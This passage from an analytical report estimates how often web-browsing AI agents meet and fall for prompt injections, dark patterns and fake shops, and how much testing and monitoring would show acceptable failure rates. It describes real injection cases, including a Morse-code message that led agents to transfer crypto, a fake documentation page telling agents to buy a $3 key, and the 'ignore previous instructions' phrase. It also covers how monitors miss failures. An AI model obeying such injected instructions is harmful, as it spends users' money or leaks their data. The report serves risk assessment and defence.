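When q is small, the result is close to 50 × q. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but even if they aren't, the chance that a task fails can't exceed k × q. A target of one failed task in 1,000 requires a per-action failure rate of about one in 50,000.

For example, with eight injections per million pages and a susceptibility of 0.6%, the chance of failure per page (q) is about one in 21 million, and about one in 420,000 tasks of 50 pages each would go wrong.

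### A worked example

The example uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Page views per day | 1 billion | Assumed |
| Pages with an explicit injection | 8 per million | Measured in a crawl, assumed to hold for agents' page views |
| Injections that the agent obeys | 0.6% | Measured for closed models that only summarized pages (5 of 800 runs) |
| Pages with a command injection | 0.12 per million | Upper limit, because the 141 pages come from three sources |
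| Budget for command injections | 1 per day | Assumed |
| Shopping tasks per day | 1 million | Assumed |
| Tasks that meet a dark pattern | 11.1% | Measured per shop, assumes one shop per task |
| Budget for dark patterns | 100 per day | Assumed |

**All injections.** Agents meet about 8,000 injections a day and obey 48. Most of the 48 would do little damage, such as turning a summary into random numbers or a story. The rate of 8 per million applies only to agents that read a page's complete code and headers. Agents that read extracted text would meet about 2,700 injections a day. In that format, all models except the small ones obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of injections, so they would obey 65 to 92 a day.

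Agents meet at most 118 command injections a day, so a budget of one success a day allows a susceptibility of 0.85%. If commands succeed as often as other injections did in the test of seven full agents, between 0.6 and 4.7 of the 118 would succeed each day, depending on the agent. Many of the agents that meet these injections couldn't run the commands anyway.

**Dark patterns.** Agents encounter dark patterns in 111,000 tasks a day, so a budget of 100 failures a day lets them fall for the patterns in only 0.09% of those tasks. The agents in *SusBench* fell for 32% to 38% of the patterns they responded to, which would mean at least 35,000 failures a day.

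The allowed failure rate is nine times higher for commands than for purchases, even though a wiped database is far worse than an unwanted purchase. Agents meet commands about 940 times less often, while the budget for them is only 100 times smaller. The target for a hazard as severe as this can be lenient only while the hazard is rare enough to offset its severity.

If command injections became 100 times as common, agents would meet 11,750 a day and could obey only 0.0085% of them, about a tenth of the allowed rate for dark patterns. The two allowed rates would be equal if injections became a little over nine times as common. Even after a hundredfold increase, only one page in 85,000 would contain a command, so a target based on how rare injections are today could become far too lenient without most users noticing any change in the web.

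### How much do agents browse now?

Agents probably load fewer than a billion pages a day at present, though an analyst cited in Fortune (2026) points out that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic and that no provider sees activity across the whole web.

Many published counts also combine agents with crawlers. The security company DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but two of Meta's crawlers made half of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Agentic browsers made only 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. Crawler traffic is also a poor measure of growth in agent traffic, since Akamai reported that AI bot traffic grew by 42% while agentic traffic declined.

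One estimate of the total starts with the number of users. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by October 21, and that a quarter of them use it daily. If each of those 2.5 million daily users gives it one ten-page task a day, Muse loads 25 million pages a day. Muse made 59% of the agent requests that the company HUMAN Security recorded in October, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). At that share, all agents would load about 42 million pages a day.

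Another way to estimate agents' daily page views is to start with their share of traffic. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) found that agents were 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors to the sites of a few dozen customers of Packer's bot-detection service, or 0.35% after excluding other bots. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) covers 979 shopping sites with especially heavy agent traffic. On November 28, the busiest day, these sites had 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human ones, so agents made up 0.09% of sessions. If 350 million people in the US and Canada each open 50 pages a day (an assumption), shares of 0.09% and 0.35% imply about 16 million and 61 million agent page views a day.

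The two methods leave out most use outside North America, and they agree partly by luck. Still, they suggest that agents visit tens of millions of pages a day. At 50 million pages, agents would meet about 400 injections and six command injections a day. If we accept one successful command injection a day, agents could fall for about 17% of them.

That margin could disappear quickly. HUMAN's October total was 2.6 times September's, and three more months of growth at that rate would turn 50 million into nearly 900 million. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) also reports that the weekly agent sessions recorded by Microsoft Clarity nearly doubled in three weeks. Some of this growth came from new product launches, so it may not last. In Thanksgiving week, Clarity recorded only 23% more agent sessions per day than in the previous six days.

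The assumed million shopping tasks a day is closer to current traffic. The 979 shops together averaged about 394,000 agent sessions a day, although one task can involve sessions at several shops. Clarity detected a purchase in only 0.2% of these sessions (10,251 of 5.1 million over 13 days), and the user may have taken over from the agent for some of those purchases.

In an earlier Clarity sample, 25% of agent sessions included a checkout event, compared with 15% of human sessions (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). Rijo notes that these percentages seem to cover fewer than a quarter of the 5.2 million sessions studied. HUMAN found that 1.9% of requests reached checkout. At around ten requests per session, that could mean up to 19% of sessions, which is not far from Clarity's 25%.

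The low purchase rate changes the dark-pattern example. A million shopping sessions a day would include only 2,000 purchases. If 0.1% to 6% of shops have a hidden charge or subscription, agents would meet one in 2 to 120 purchases a day. A budget of 100 harms a day would then allow a susceptibility of at least 83%. But that budget would also allow a hidden charge on one purchase in 20, which few buyers would accept. The budget for harms that happen only during a purchase should therefore be set as a share of purchases.

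### No worse than a person

One way to set the budget is to require that an agent cause no more harm than its user would have caused doing the same task:

allowed susceptibility = person's susceptibility × (person's exposure rate ÷ agent's exposure rate)

If an agent shopping for shoes opens twice as many fake shops as a person would, it can fall for each one at most half as often as the person if it is to be scammed no more often overall.

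This standard matches the choice users face between doing a task themselves and delegating it. It also avoids putting a price on each harm. *SusBench* shows how the standard would apply to dark patterns, because it tested people and agents on the same ones. Agents met the standard for fake social proof, which misled them 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 9% for people. They failed it for preselected options, which misled them 63% to 87% of the time, compared with 56% for people.

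Agents can't yet be compared with people on fake shops, because *ScamWorld* didn't test people. The result of a comparison also depends on which people are the baseline. A standard based on the young, well-educated participants in *SusBench* would probably be stricter than one based on the whole population.

A standard based on human susceptibility doesn't work well for prompt injection, because it would allow agents a failure rate close to zero. People never see most injections, and a person who did see one would be unlikely to follow an instruction to answer with random numbers. An operator could instead compare total harm across all hazards and let an agent's resistance to other tricks offset some obeyed injections, but the operator would still have to judge how bad each harm is.

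Even an agent that meets the standard could increase total harm. People will delegate tasks they would never have done themselves, such as checking 40 shops for a lower price, and each extra task carries some risk.

### Losses that payment systems already bear

A second approach uses the fraud rate in existing payment systems as the limit. In 2024, payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, according to EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's summary of a joint report with the European Central Bank.

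That percentage is the wrong one for shopping because the full EBA and ECB report covers credit transfers, direct debits, cash withdrawals and e-money as well as cards, and large bank transfers probably account for most of the value. According to The Paypers, fraud in the first half of 2023 made up 0.031% of card payments by value and 0.015% by number, but only 0.001% of credit transfers by value.

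At 0.015%, a million purchases could include 150 frauds. The allowed susceptibility to fake shops then depends on how many of them an agent tries to buy from:

| Assumption | Attempts to buy from a fake shop, per million purchase tasks | Allowed susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% of shop pages are fake, and the agent tries to buy from every fake shop it opens | 12,000 | 1.25% |
| 0.26% of shop pages are fake, and the agent picks one of the shops it opens at random | 2,600 | 5.8% |
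| 0.01% of pages are fake, and the agent tries to buy from every fake shop it opens | 455 | 33% |

*ScamWorld* measured failure rates of 16% to 49%, with an average of 31%. Every model's rate is too high under the first two assumptions, but the average rate would be acceptable under the third. Measuring how often agents encounter fake shops is therefore at least as important as measuring how the agents behave.

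The fraud rate by value can cover hazards of different severity. The average Muse purchase is over $200, according to Osmonbekov, and 0.031% of $200 is about six cents. Dividing by the cost of each harm gives:

allowed susceptibility = allowed loss per purchase ÷ (exposure rate per purchase × loss per harm)

*Dark Patterns at Scale* describes a hidden subscription that cost $95. The acceptable failure rate for an agent would be 65% if 0.1% of purchases involved something similar, but only 1.1% if 6% did. Tests suggest that agents fall for between 12% and 92% of such patterns, so whether their failure rate is acceptable again depends on how often they encounter them, which is uncertain.

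This approach's main advantage is that it uses a published rate from a system people already use, but using the system doesn't mean they agreed to the losses. The EBA reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scams had tricked them into making payments. Losses on cards issued in the area also rose by 29% in a year, so a budget tied to this rate would allow more failures as fraud got worse.

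Fraud statistics also probably leave out most dark patterns, because a customer who misses a pre-ticked box has technically agreed to pay. Some of an agent's losses could also add to existing fraud, so a budget equal to the current rate could allow up to twice as much fraud in total.

### Bands for failure on demand

Engineers face a similar problem with safety equipment such as an emergency shutdown valve, which is idle most of the time but has to work when something goes wrong. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such equipment into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. For a web agent, each encounter with a hazard is a demand, so this probability corresponds to the agent's susceptibility.

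| Level | Failures per demand | Measured agent rates in the band |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 10% | Fake shops, most dark patterns that cost money |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | Phishing pages, real-world injections for four of seven agents |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Real-world injections for GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | None |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | None |

The 0.85% limit for command injections is in the SIL 2 band, and the 0.09% limit for dark patterns is in SIL 3. These bands separate susceptibility from exposure and give engineers common terms for how much reliability a given danger requires.

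The bands above apply only to equipment that faces at most one demand a year. For more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. A single user whose agent loads 50 pages a day would meet an injection about once every seven years, so the bands apply. All agents together would meet 8,000 injections a day in the worked example. If one injected command a day succeeded, that would be about 0.04 failures an hour, roughly 4,000 times the most that even the lowest level permits. Whether an agent looks adequate can therefore depend on whether the system being assessed is one user's agent or the whole deployment.

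An agent that fails on 0.5% of demands in a test hasn't reached SIL 2 on that result alone, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design, check and maintain a system. Nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning the way they would inspect the logic of a shutdown valve. The bands also don't show how much harm is tolerable, so engineers first decide how many accidents they can accept and then divide by the number of demands, as in the harm budget.

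For purchases, the card-fraud rate seems the most practical of the three standards, because it is public and covers a similar kind of loss. For dark patterns, comparing agents with people works better, because both can encounter the same page. Neither standard helps much with injected commands, so an operator has to choose and justify a failure rate for those, and can then use the bands to see how demanding it is.

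### What safeguards do to the sum

Safeguards can reduce exposure, or stop a harm after the agent has been misled. If a blocklist prevents a share b of encounters, and user confirmation stops a share c of the remaining failures, the formula becomes:

expected harms = page views × exposure rate × (1 − b) × susceptibility × (1 − c)

The first row of the table below repeats the first row of the fake-shop calculation. In a million purchase tasks, an agent tries to buy from 12,000 fake shops and pays 31% of them, resulting in 3,720 losses against a budget of 150.

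| Safeguard | Share of losses prevented | Losses left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3,720 |
| General phishing blocklist | 0.46% | 3,703 |
| Specialized scam blocklist | 41% | 2,195 |
| User confirmation | 45% | 2,046 |
| Scam blocklist and user confirmation | 68% | 1,207 |

The 0.46% is the share of fraudulent sites that Google Safe Browsing and similar systems detected in an earlier study. Scam domains received an average of 59% of their visits on their first active day, so a list that added every domain after one day would prevent about 41% of visits. Real lists miss some domains altogether. The 45% for confirmation, explained below, is optimistic.

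Blocklists work better against injections, which stay online longer. Blocking the 179 hosts where Khodayari and colleagues found injections placed by the site's own operator would reduce exposure from 8 to 1.8 pages per million and more than quadruple the allowed susceptibility.

An allowlist limits an agent to approved sites. For purchases, it could exclude nearly all fake shops, but it would also exclude honest small ones. It does little against dark patterns, which *Dark Patterns at Scale* found more often on popular shops, and it doesn't stop outsiders from posting injections on an approved site. One compromise is to let the agent read any site but enter payment details only on approved ones. The agent could still recommend a fake shop but couldn't pay it.

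Asking users to confirm each payment would interrupt them rarely. At a purchase rate of 0.2%, a million shopping sessions would produce 2,000 confirmation requests. No study covered here measured how many mistakes users would catch. The 45% in the table comes from *ScamWorld*, in which agents had mentioned a specific risk in 45% of the cases where they were deceived. If the software showed these warnings to users, and every user who saw one stopped the payment, confirmation would prevent 45% of the losses.

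European rules require strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in at least two ways. This step may reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require it, though other differences between those payments could account for part of the gap. But authentication only shows that the right person approved the payment, and fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into approving payments themselves. A user who trusts a fake shop would also approve the payment when an agent asks.

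A confirmation screen also has to show the user what the agent missed. Showing the same page again might not help, because people in *SusBench* overlooked hidden information 82% of the time. A summary written by the agent will leave out any subscription the agent overlooked. It would be safer for the software to take the total and any recurring charge from the payment request.

### When safeguards fail together

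Multiplying (1 − b) by (1 − c) assumes that confirmation works as well on scams the blocklist misses as on those it catches, but it may work less well. A shop that opened yesterday won't be on the blocklist yet, and a cautious user who searches for complaints won't find any. The 1,207 losses in the last row are therefore probably an underestimate.

The error can be larger with a better safeguard. When Wu and colleagues asked models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams. Suppose an operator runs this check before every payment and it also catches 97% of fake shops. If the check fails independently of the agent, 3% of the 3,720 losses remain, or 112, which is within the budget of 150. But the scams it misses might be the most convincing ones, which also deceive the agent. If the agent pays every fake shop that the check misses, the remaining losses are 3%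 of 12,000, or 360.

The general rule for two safeguards is:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Tests usually measure each safeguard separately, so they don't measure how often both fail together. Engineers often estimate this with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that have a common cause and defeat both at once. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If 10% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, both fail in about 11 cases in 10,000, though the second still stops about 89% of what gets past the first.

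If both safeguards use the same model, they will tend to fail on the same attacks. Khodayari and colleagues recorded whether each model recognized the injection as well as whether it obeyed. Models recognized the injection in 16% of all runs, but in only 6 of the 81 runs in which they obeyed it. If recognition and obedience were unrelated, the expected number would be 13. Most of the difference comes from small models, which obeyed most often and recognized injections least often. An operator who used copies of a small model as both agent and guard would have two safeguards that are weak against the same injections.

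Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A spending limit enforced by the payment provider still works when the model, the blocklist and the user all miss a scam. It limits the loss from each failure, not the number of failures, so it raises the allowed susceptibility when the budget is set in money. If it cut the average loss from $200 to $50, the same budget would allow four times as many failures.

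## How much testing would show that an agent meets the target?

To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets the targets in the previous section, testers would need about 240 to 3,300 encounters with the hazard and no failures. That is feasible if they include the hazard in every test. If they instead waited for agents to meet command injections while browsing, they would need about three billion page views.

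### The rule of three

Suppose an agent falls for a hazard with probability p each time it meets one, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

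If an agent has no failures in n encounters, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 encounters without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, as long as n is above 30.

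The rule also means that supporting a target failure rate of p takes about 3/p encounters without a failure. The last column below uses the exposure rates from the previous section and ten page views per shopping task.

| Hazard | Target | Clean encounters needed | Page views needed if the agent just browses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shops | 1.25% | 238 | 200,000 |
| Command injections | 0.85% | 351 | 3 billion |
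| Dark patterns in shops | 0.09% | 3,327 | 300,000 |

Operators can test agents on dark patterns by having them browse the web, because dark patterns are common. If an operator applied the same 0.09% target to all explicit injections, which appear on about eight pages per million, an agent would have to load over 400 million pages to meet enough of them for the test.

A good agent can fail a test that allows no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is a tenth of the target, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the required number of encounters. A test that allows one failure needs more encounters, about 5,300 instead of 3,300 for dark patterns.

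### Concentrating the hazards

Testers can avoid most of the browsing by measuring how often the agent fails on hazards they supply, then multiplying by the exposure rate from crawls. If an agent gets through 351 encounters with command injections without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.85%. Multiplying that by an exposure rate of 0.12 per million pages gives an upper bound of one successful command per billion page views. Establishing the same bound through browsing alone would take three billion page views.

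Adding up such bounds for several hazards makes the total too pessimistic, because the true rates are unlikely to all be close to their upper bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that decisions should use the full range of plausible rates and any earlier evidence about them. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after n clean encounters is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the upper bound. An expected rate fits a harm budget better than an upper bound does, because the budget is an expected number of harms, but it depends on what the tester assumed before the test.

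The multiplication is valid only if the test hazards represent those the agent would meet. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, an agent could resist every injection that begins "ignore all previous instructions" but obey every one phrased as a polite request in a shared document. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind statistical guarantees for agents on multi-step tasks.

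The two main collections of prompt injections are quite different. In the crawl data from Khodayari and colleagues, half were in HTTP headers, and nearly all tried directly to override the task. In the collection by Chen and colleagues, which came mostly from a deployed browser agent, 57% were in user posts, shared documents or messages, and only 11% were of the "ignore previous instructions" type. They differ partly because the crawl's search phrases could find only explicit overrides. Still, a test set built from the crawl would contain almost none of the emails and documents in which the browser agent met many of its injections.

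### Are current benchmarks large enough?

The table shows the lowest upper bound that each test could support if an agent never failed.

| Test | Encounters per agent | Bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 2.3% |
| *SusBench* | 313 | 0.95% |
| *ScamWorld* | 377 | 0.79% |
| *DECEPTICON* | 700 | 0.43% |
| Chen and colleagues, agent test | 1,024 | 0.29% |

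None of these could show that an agent meets the 0.09% target for dark patterns. General benchmarks of web agents are no larger. Guo and colleagues list three, with 300 to 812 tasks. The bound for a single type of dark pattern is much weaker. *SusBench* has only about 35 tasks per type, so a perfect score on one type would leave an upper bound of about 8% on the agent's failure rate.

The tests for the other two targets are, in principle, large enough. *ScamWorld* could show that an agent meets the fake-shop target, but the agents tested paid far too many fake shops to meet it. In the test by Chen and colleagues, three agents had failure rates below the 0.85% target for command injections. Each failed only five or six times, but the 95% upper bounds on their rates are 1.0% to 1.2%, so the test doesn't show that any of them meets the target. If GPT-5.5 kept failing at the same rate, about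 1,850 tasks would be enough to show that it does. The full test set has 9,175 attacked pages, so a larger run wouldn't need new material.

These bounds also assume that the encounters are independent. Each agent attempted each *DECEPTICON* task ten times, for 7,000 attempts in all, but an agent that avoids a trick once will probably avoid it again. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

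Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ρ at 0.1, the 7,000 attempts are equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones, just enough for the 0.09% target. With ρ at 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1,300. Nobody has reported ρ for this test. Similarly, up to 64 revisions of one injection count as one trial, because each revision depends on how the last one failed.

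Kaur found a similar shortage in eight test suites for AI models. The largest had 2,100 items, so even a perfect score would only give an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. A model that produced harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in a 520-prompt suite. By contrast, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the rule of three to set its sample size, and calls for a few hundred runs per condition to show that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time.

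### Lessons from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers debated this question decades ago for software whose failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it can give it only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000.

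In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. Crashes kill 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

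The waiting times don't carry over to web agents, because the targets for agents are around one failure in 100 or 1,000 encounters, far less strict than one in a billion. Testers can also present hazards much faster than agents would meet them, because they can copy a scam site as often as they like, whereas a company can't safely stage large numbers of emergencies for its cars on public roads. If each encounter takes five minutes, 100 copies of an agent could get through 3,327 encounters in under three hours.

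Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer. Checking is also a problem when testing agents. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 followed either 2% or at least 20% of the injections, depending partly on whether partial compliance counted.

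In a 2011 article looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends more on whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Likewise, an agent test is less trustworthy if its copied websites are unrealistic or its judge misses failures.

Two of their 1993 arguments apply to agents with little change. The first is that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so a failure rate measured on shopping sites is a poor guide to how often the same agent fails when reading email. The second is that a repair can introduce new faults, so testers have to rebuild confidence after each one. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, and a clean record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one, so they would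 need to repeat the full test for each release.

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who has revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argues against starting from zero confidence. Nobody builds a car without many precautions, the researcher says, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Likewise, an agent that can't enter card details without approval needs less testing than one that can. But the earlier evidence has to be good, because Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the required reliability is far beyond what the test can measure, nearly all of the final confidence comes from what people believed beforehand.

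### What live monitoring adds

Test sets contain only the hazards that testers know about, and they go out of date as websites change. Developers can find new hazards by monitoring agents in use. They can also measure exposure directly if the software logs every page the agent opens, which pages contain a hazard, and what the agent does there.

Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, built their collection from what seem to be the most detailed monitoring data from a developer in 2026. Over roughly a year, an automatic classifier flagged about 603,000 of the pages that the deployed agent read. The researchers added pages that matched a list of suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and used a vote of three language models to check the remaining 1.09 million pages for injections. The vote confirmed injections on 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. At most about a tenth of the classifier's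 flags could have been confirmed injections, so counting raw flags would greatly exaggerate exposure.

Turning the 58,036 into an exposure rate requires the total number of pages the agent read, which Perplexity has not published. At eight injections per million pages, the agent would have read about 7.3 billion pages, or 19 million a day. That seems high for one product, since all agents together probably load tens of millions of pages a day even now. The real exposure rate may therefore be well above eight per million, at least under Chen and colleagues' broader definition of an injection.

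Checking every page is affordable only with a small detector. The one Chen and colleagues trained costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. For a billion pages a day, that comes to $180,000 a day, compared with at least $19 million for the large models they tested. But the small detector wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages in the test. Even the lower rate would mean about 14,000 false alarms per million harmless pages, so people or a second system would have to review a sample.

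Unnoticed failures make an agent look safer than it is. If monitoring catches a share d of the failures, the true failure rate is the observed rate divided by d, and the upper bound after n encounters with no observed failures becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). If half of the failures go unnoticed, the bound after 3,327 apparently clean encounters is 0.18% instead of 0.09%. Using the agent's own model as the monitor would still miss some failures. When Chen and colleagues asked models separately whether each page contained an attack, the models failed to flag 26% of the injections they had followed.

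Planted test pages can measure d. A developer could put harmless imitations of hazards, such as a fake shop that never charges the card, where working agents will encounter them, and count how many of the resulting failures the monitoring detects. If agents fall for 20 planted hazards and the monitoring detects 14, d is about 70%. Alon Hertz ran a test of this kind by registering harmless software packages that reported back when coding agents installed them. Planted hazards can look real, since most people in the *SusBench* study didn't notice that researchers had inserted them with a browser extension. Real failures may still be harder to detect than planted ones, in which case this estimate of d would be too high.

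Live encounters with the rarest hazards build up slowly. If all agents together meet about six command injections a day, as estimated earlier, their operators would have to pool about two months of logs to collect 351 encounters. A new model could come out before they finished.

Incident reports, such as complaints and disputed card payments, can reveal harms that both the tests and the logs missed. But they rarely show how many encounters ended safely, and people report serious harms more often than minor ones. In the US driving data that Kalra and Paddock cite, official reports include about three-quarters of the estimated injuries but only half of the estimated crashes. The gap is probably wider for agents, because most people would report a stolen card number but few would learn that their agent had passed over a cheaper pair of shoes.

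## Do the estimates hold once attackers respond to agents?

The estimates hold reasonably well for dark patterns and fake shops, which target people and are met by agents only by chance. They don't hold for attacks written for a particular agent or user, because the attacker can make the agent more likely both to encounter the attack and to fall for it. There is little evidence of such attacks on the open web so far. But if malicious injections keep growing at the only published rate, they will triple in a year. In the billion-page example, the highest allowable failure rate for command injections would then fall from 0.85% to 0.28%, and none of the seven agents tested on real-world injections had a failure rate that low.

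### Is a 1% failure rate good enough?

The calculations so far estimate risk as an insurer would, by multiplying exposure by susceptibility. By that measure, a modest failure rate is acceptable if the hazard is rare.

The economics of mass cybercrime support this view. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who target ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, so their attacks have to scale and make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank accounts that open to anyone who knows the name of the customer's dog. Finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Many technically possible attacks therefore never happen on a large scale. AI could weaken this argument, though, because an agent can look up a dog's name much more cheaply than a person.

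From a security standpoint, an average failure rate is the wrong measure, because an attacker will look for the few attacks that still work and needs only one success to steal private data. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the programmer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". He argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that even stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

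If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Attackers who learn from their failures can do better. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, 0.49% of the original injections worked on GPT-5.5. At that rate, at least one of 64 independent attempts would have worked on 27% of tasks, but injections revised after each failure worked on 65%.

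However, the attacker's skill and the agent's setup can matter more than the number of attempts. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge to make an email assistant reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, that suggests a success rate below 0.05% per attempt, at least for volunteers attacking this setup. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers with up to 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in 79% of cases.

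### Chance encounters and chosen targets

Each view fits a different kind of attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many users they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need to be able to identify victims who are worth more than average.

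The actuarial view suits fake shops, dark patterns and prank injections, because a user's risk depends on how often their agent happens to open such a page. The security view suits an agent that handles an executive's email or controls a large cryptocurrency wallet. If someone sends that agent a malicious message, its exposure to the attack is close to 100%, regardless of the rate measured in a crawl.

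A theft in May 2026 fits the second pattern. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker's Morse code message on X tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had first given the Grok-linked wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and about 80% of the funds later came back. The attacker could see the wallet's balance on a public blockchain and could reach Grok at almost no cost, because anyone on X could write to it.

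An attack on a popular model combines features of both kinds. The attacker tailors a page to the model once, and can then use it against everyone whose agent runs on that model. The actuarial formula still works, but it depends on the share of injections that are tailored, which nobody has measured.

### Are malicious injections becoming more common?

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). In two years it would grow ninefold, and the limit for command injections would be roughly as strict as the one for dark patterns.

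Three months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast. Google didn't publish the counts, and if they rose from, say, 50 pages to 66, chance alone could explain the increase.

Archive data from Khodayari and colleagues provide a rough check. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. If nobody removed any injections during that year, the total grew by 52% (1 ÷ 0.658 ≈ 1.52), or by 71% if every page without an archived copy was new. Any removals would make the true growth lower. Tripling in a year would therefore be much faster than growth in the year to October 2025, unless malicious injections are growing faster than the pranks and anti-scraping notices that make up most of the total.

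The 2026 scans of headers and llms.txt files can't settle this, because neither repeated an earlier scan. There seems to be no published growth rate for any period after February.

The attacks Google found were mostly crude. The security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either, but it saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools (Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections. That could mean shared tools or people copying a joke. Either way, a filter that recognized those 54 templates would catch most of the injections in the crawl data but could easily miss a newly written one.

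Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers are using AI agents to reduce their costs.

Confirmed losses are still rare. The Grok theft is one, but it began with a message on X, not with a page that an agent came across while browsing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange used one of its internal AI tools from a computer they had already hijacked. There is no report that a web page misled an agent in that case. Small losses could easily go unreported, because few users would trace a $3 charge to hidden text on a page.

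### What an attacker can earn

Someone deciding whether to plant a malicious page might estimate:

expected profit = agents that open the page × success rate × gain per success − cost of making and promoting the page

Zscaler describes one such scam, in which a website posed as documentation for a Python library and told agents, partly in hidden text, to buy a $3 license key to fix an error. The scammer had filled the page with keywords so it would rank high in search results for that library. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had browsing and payment tools, with no spending limit and no real money. Four of the models (15%) paid.

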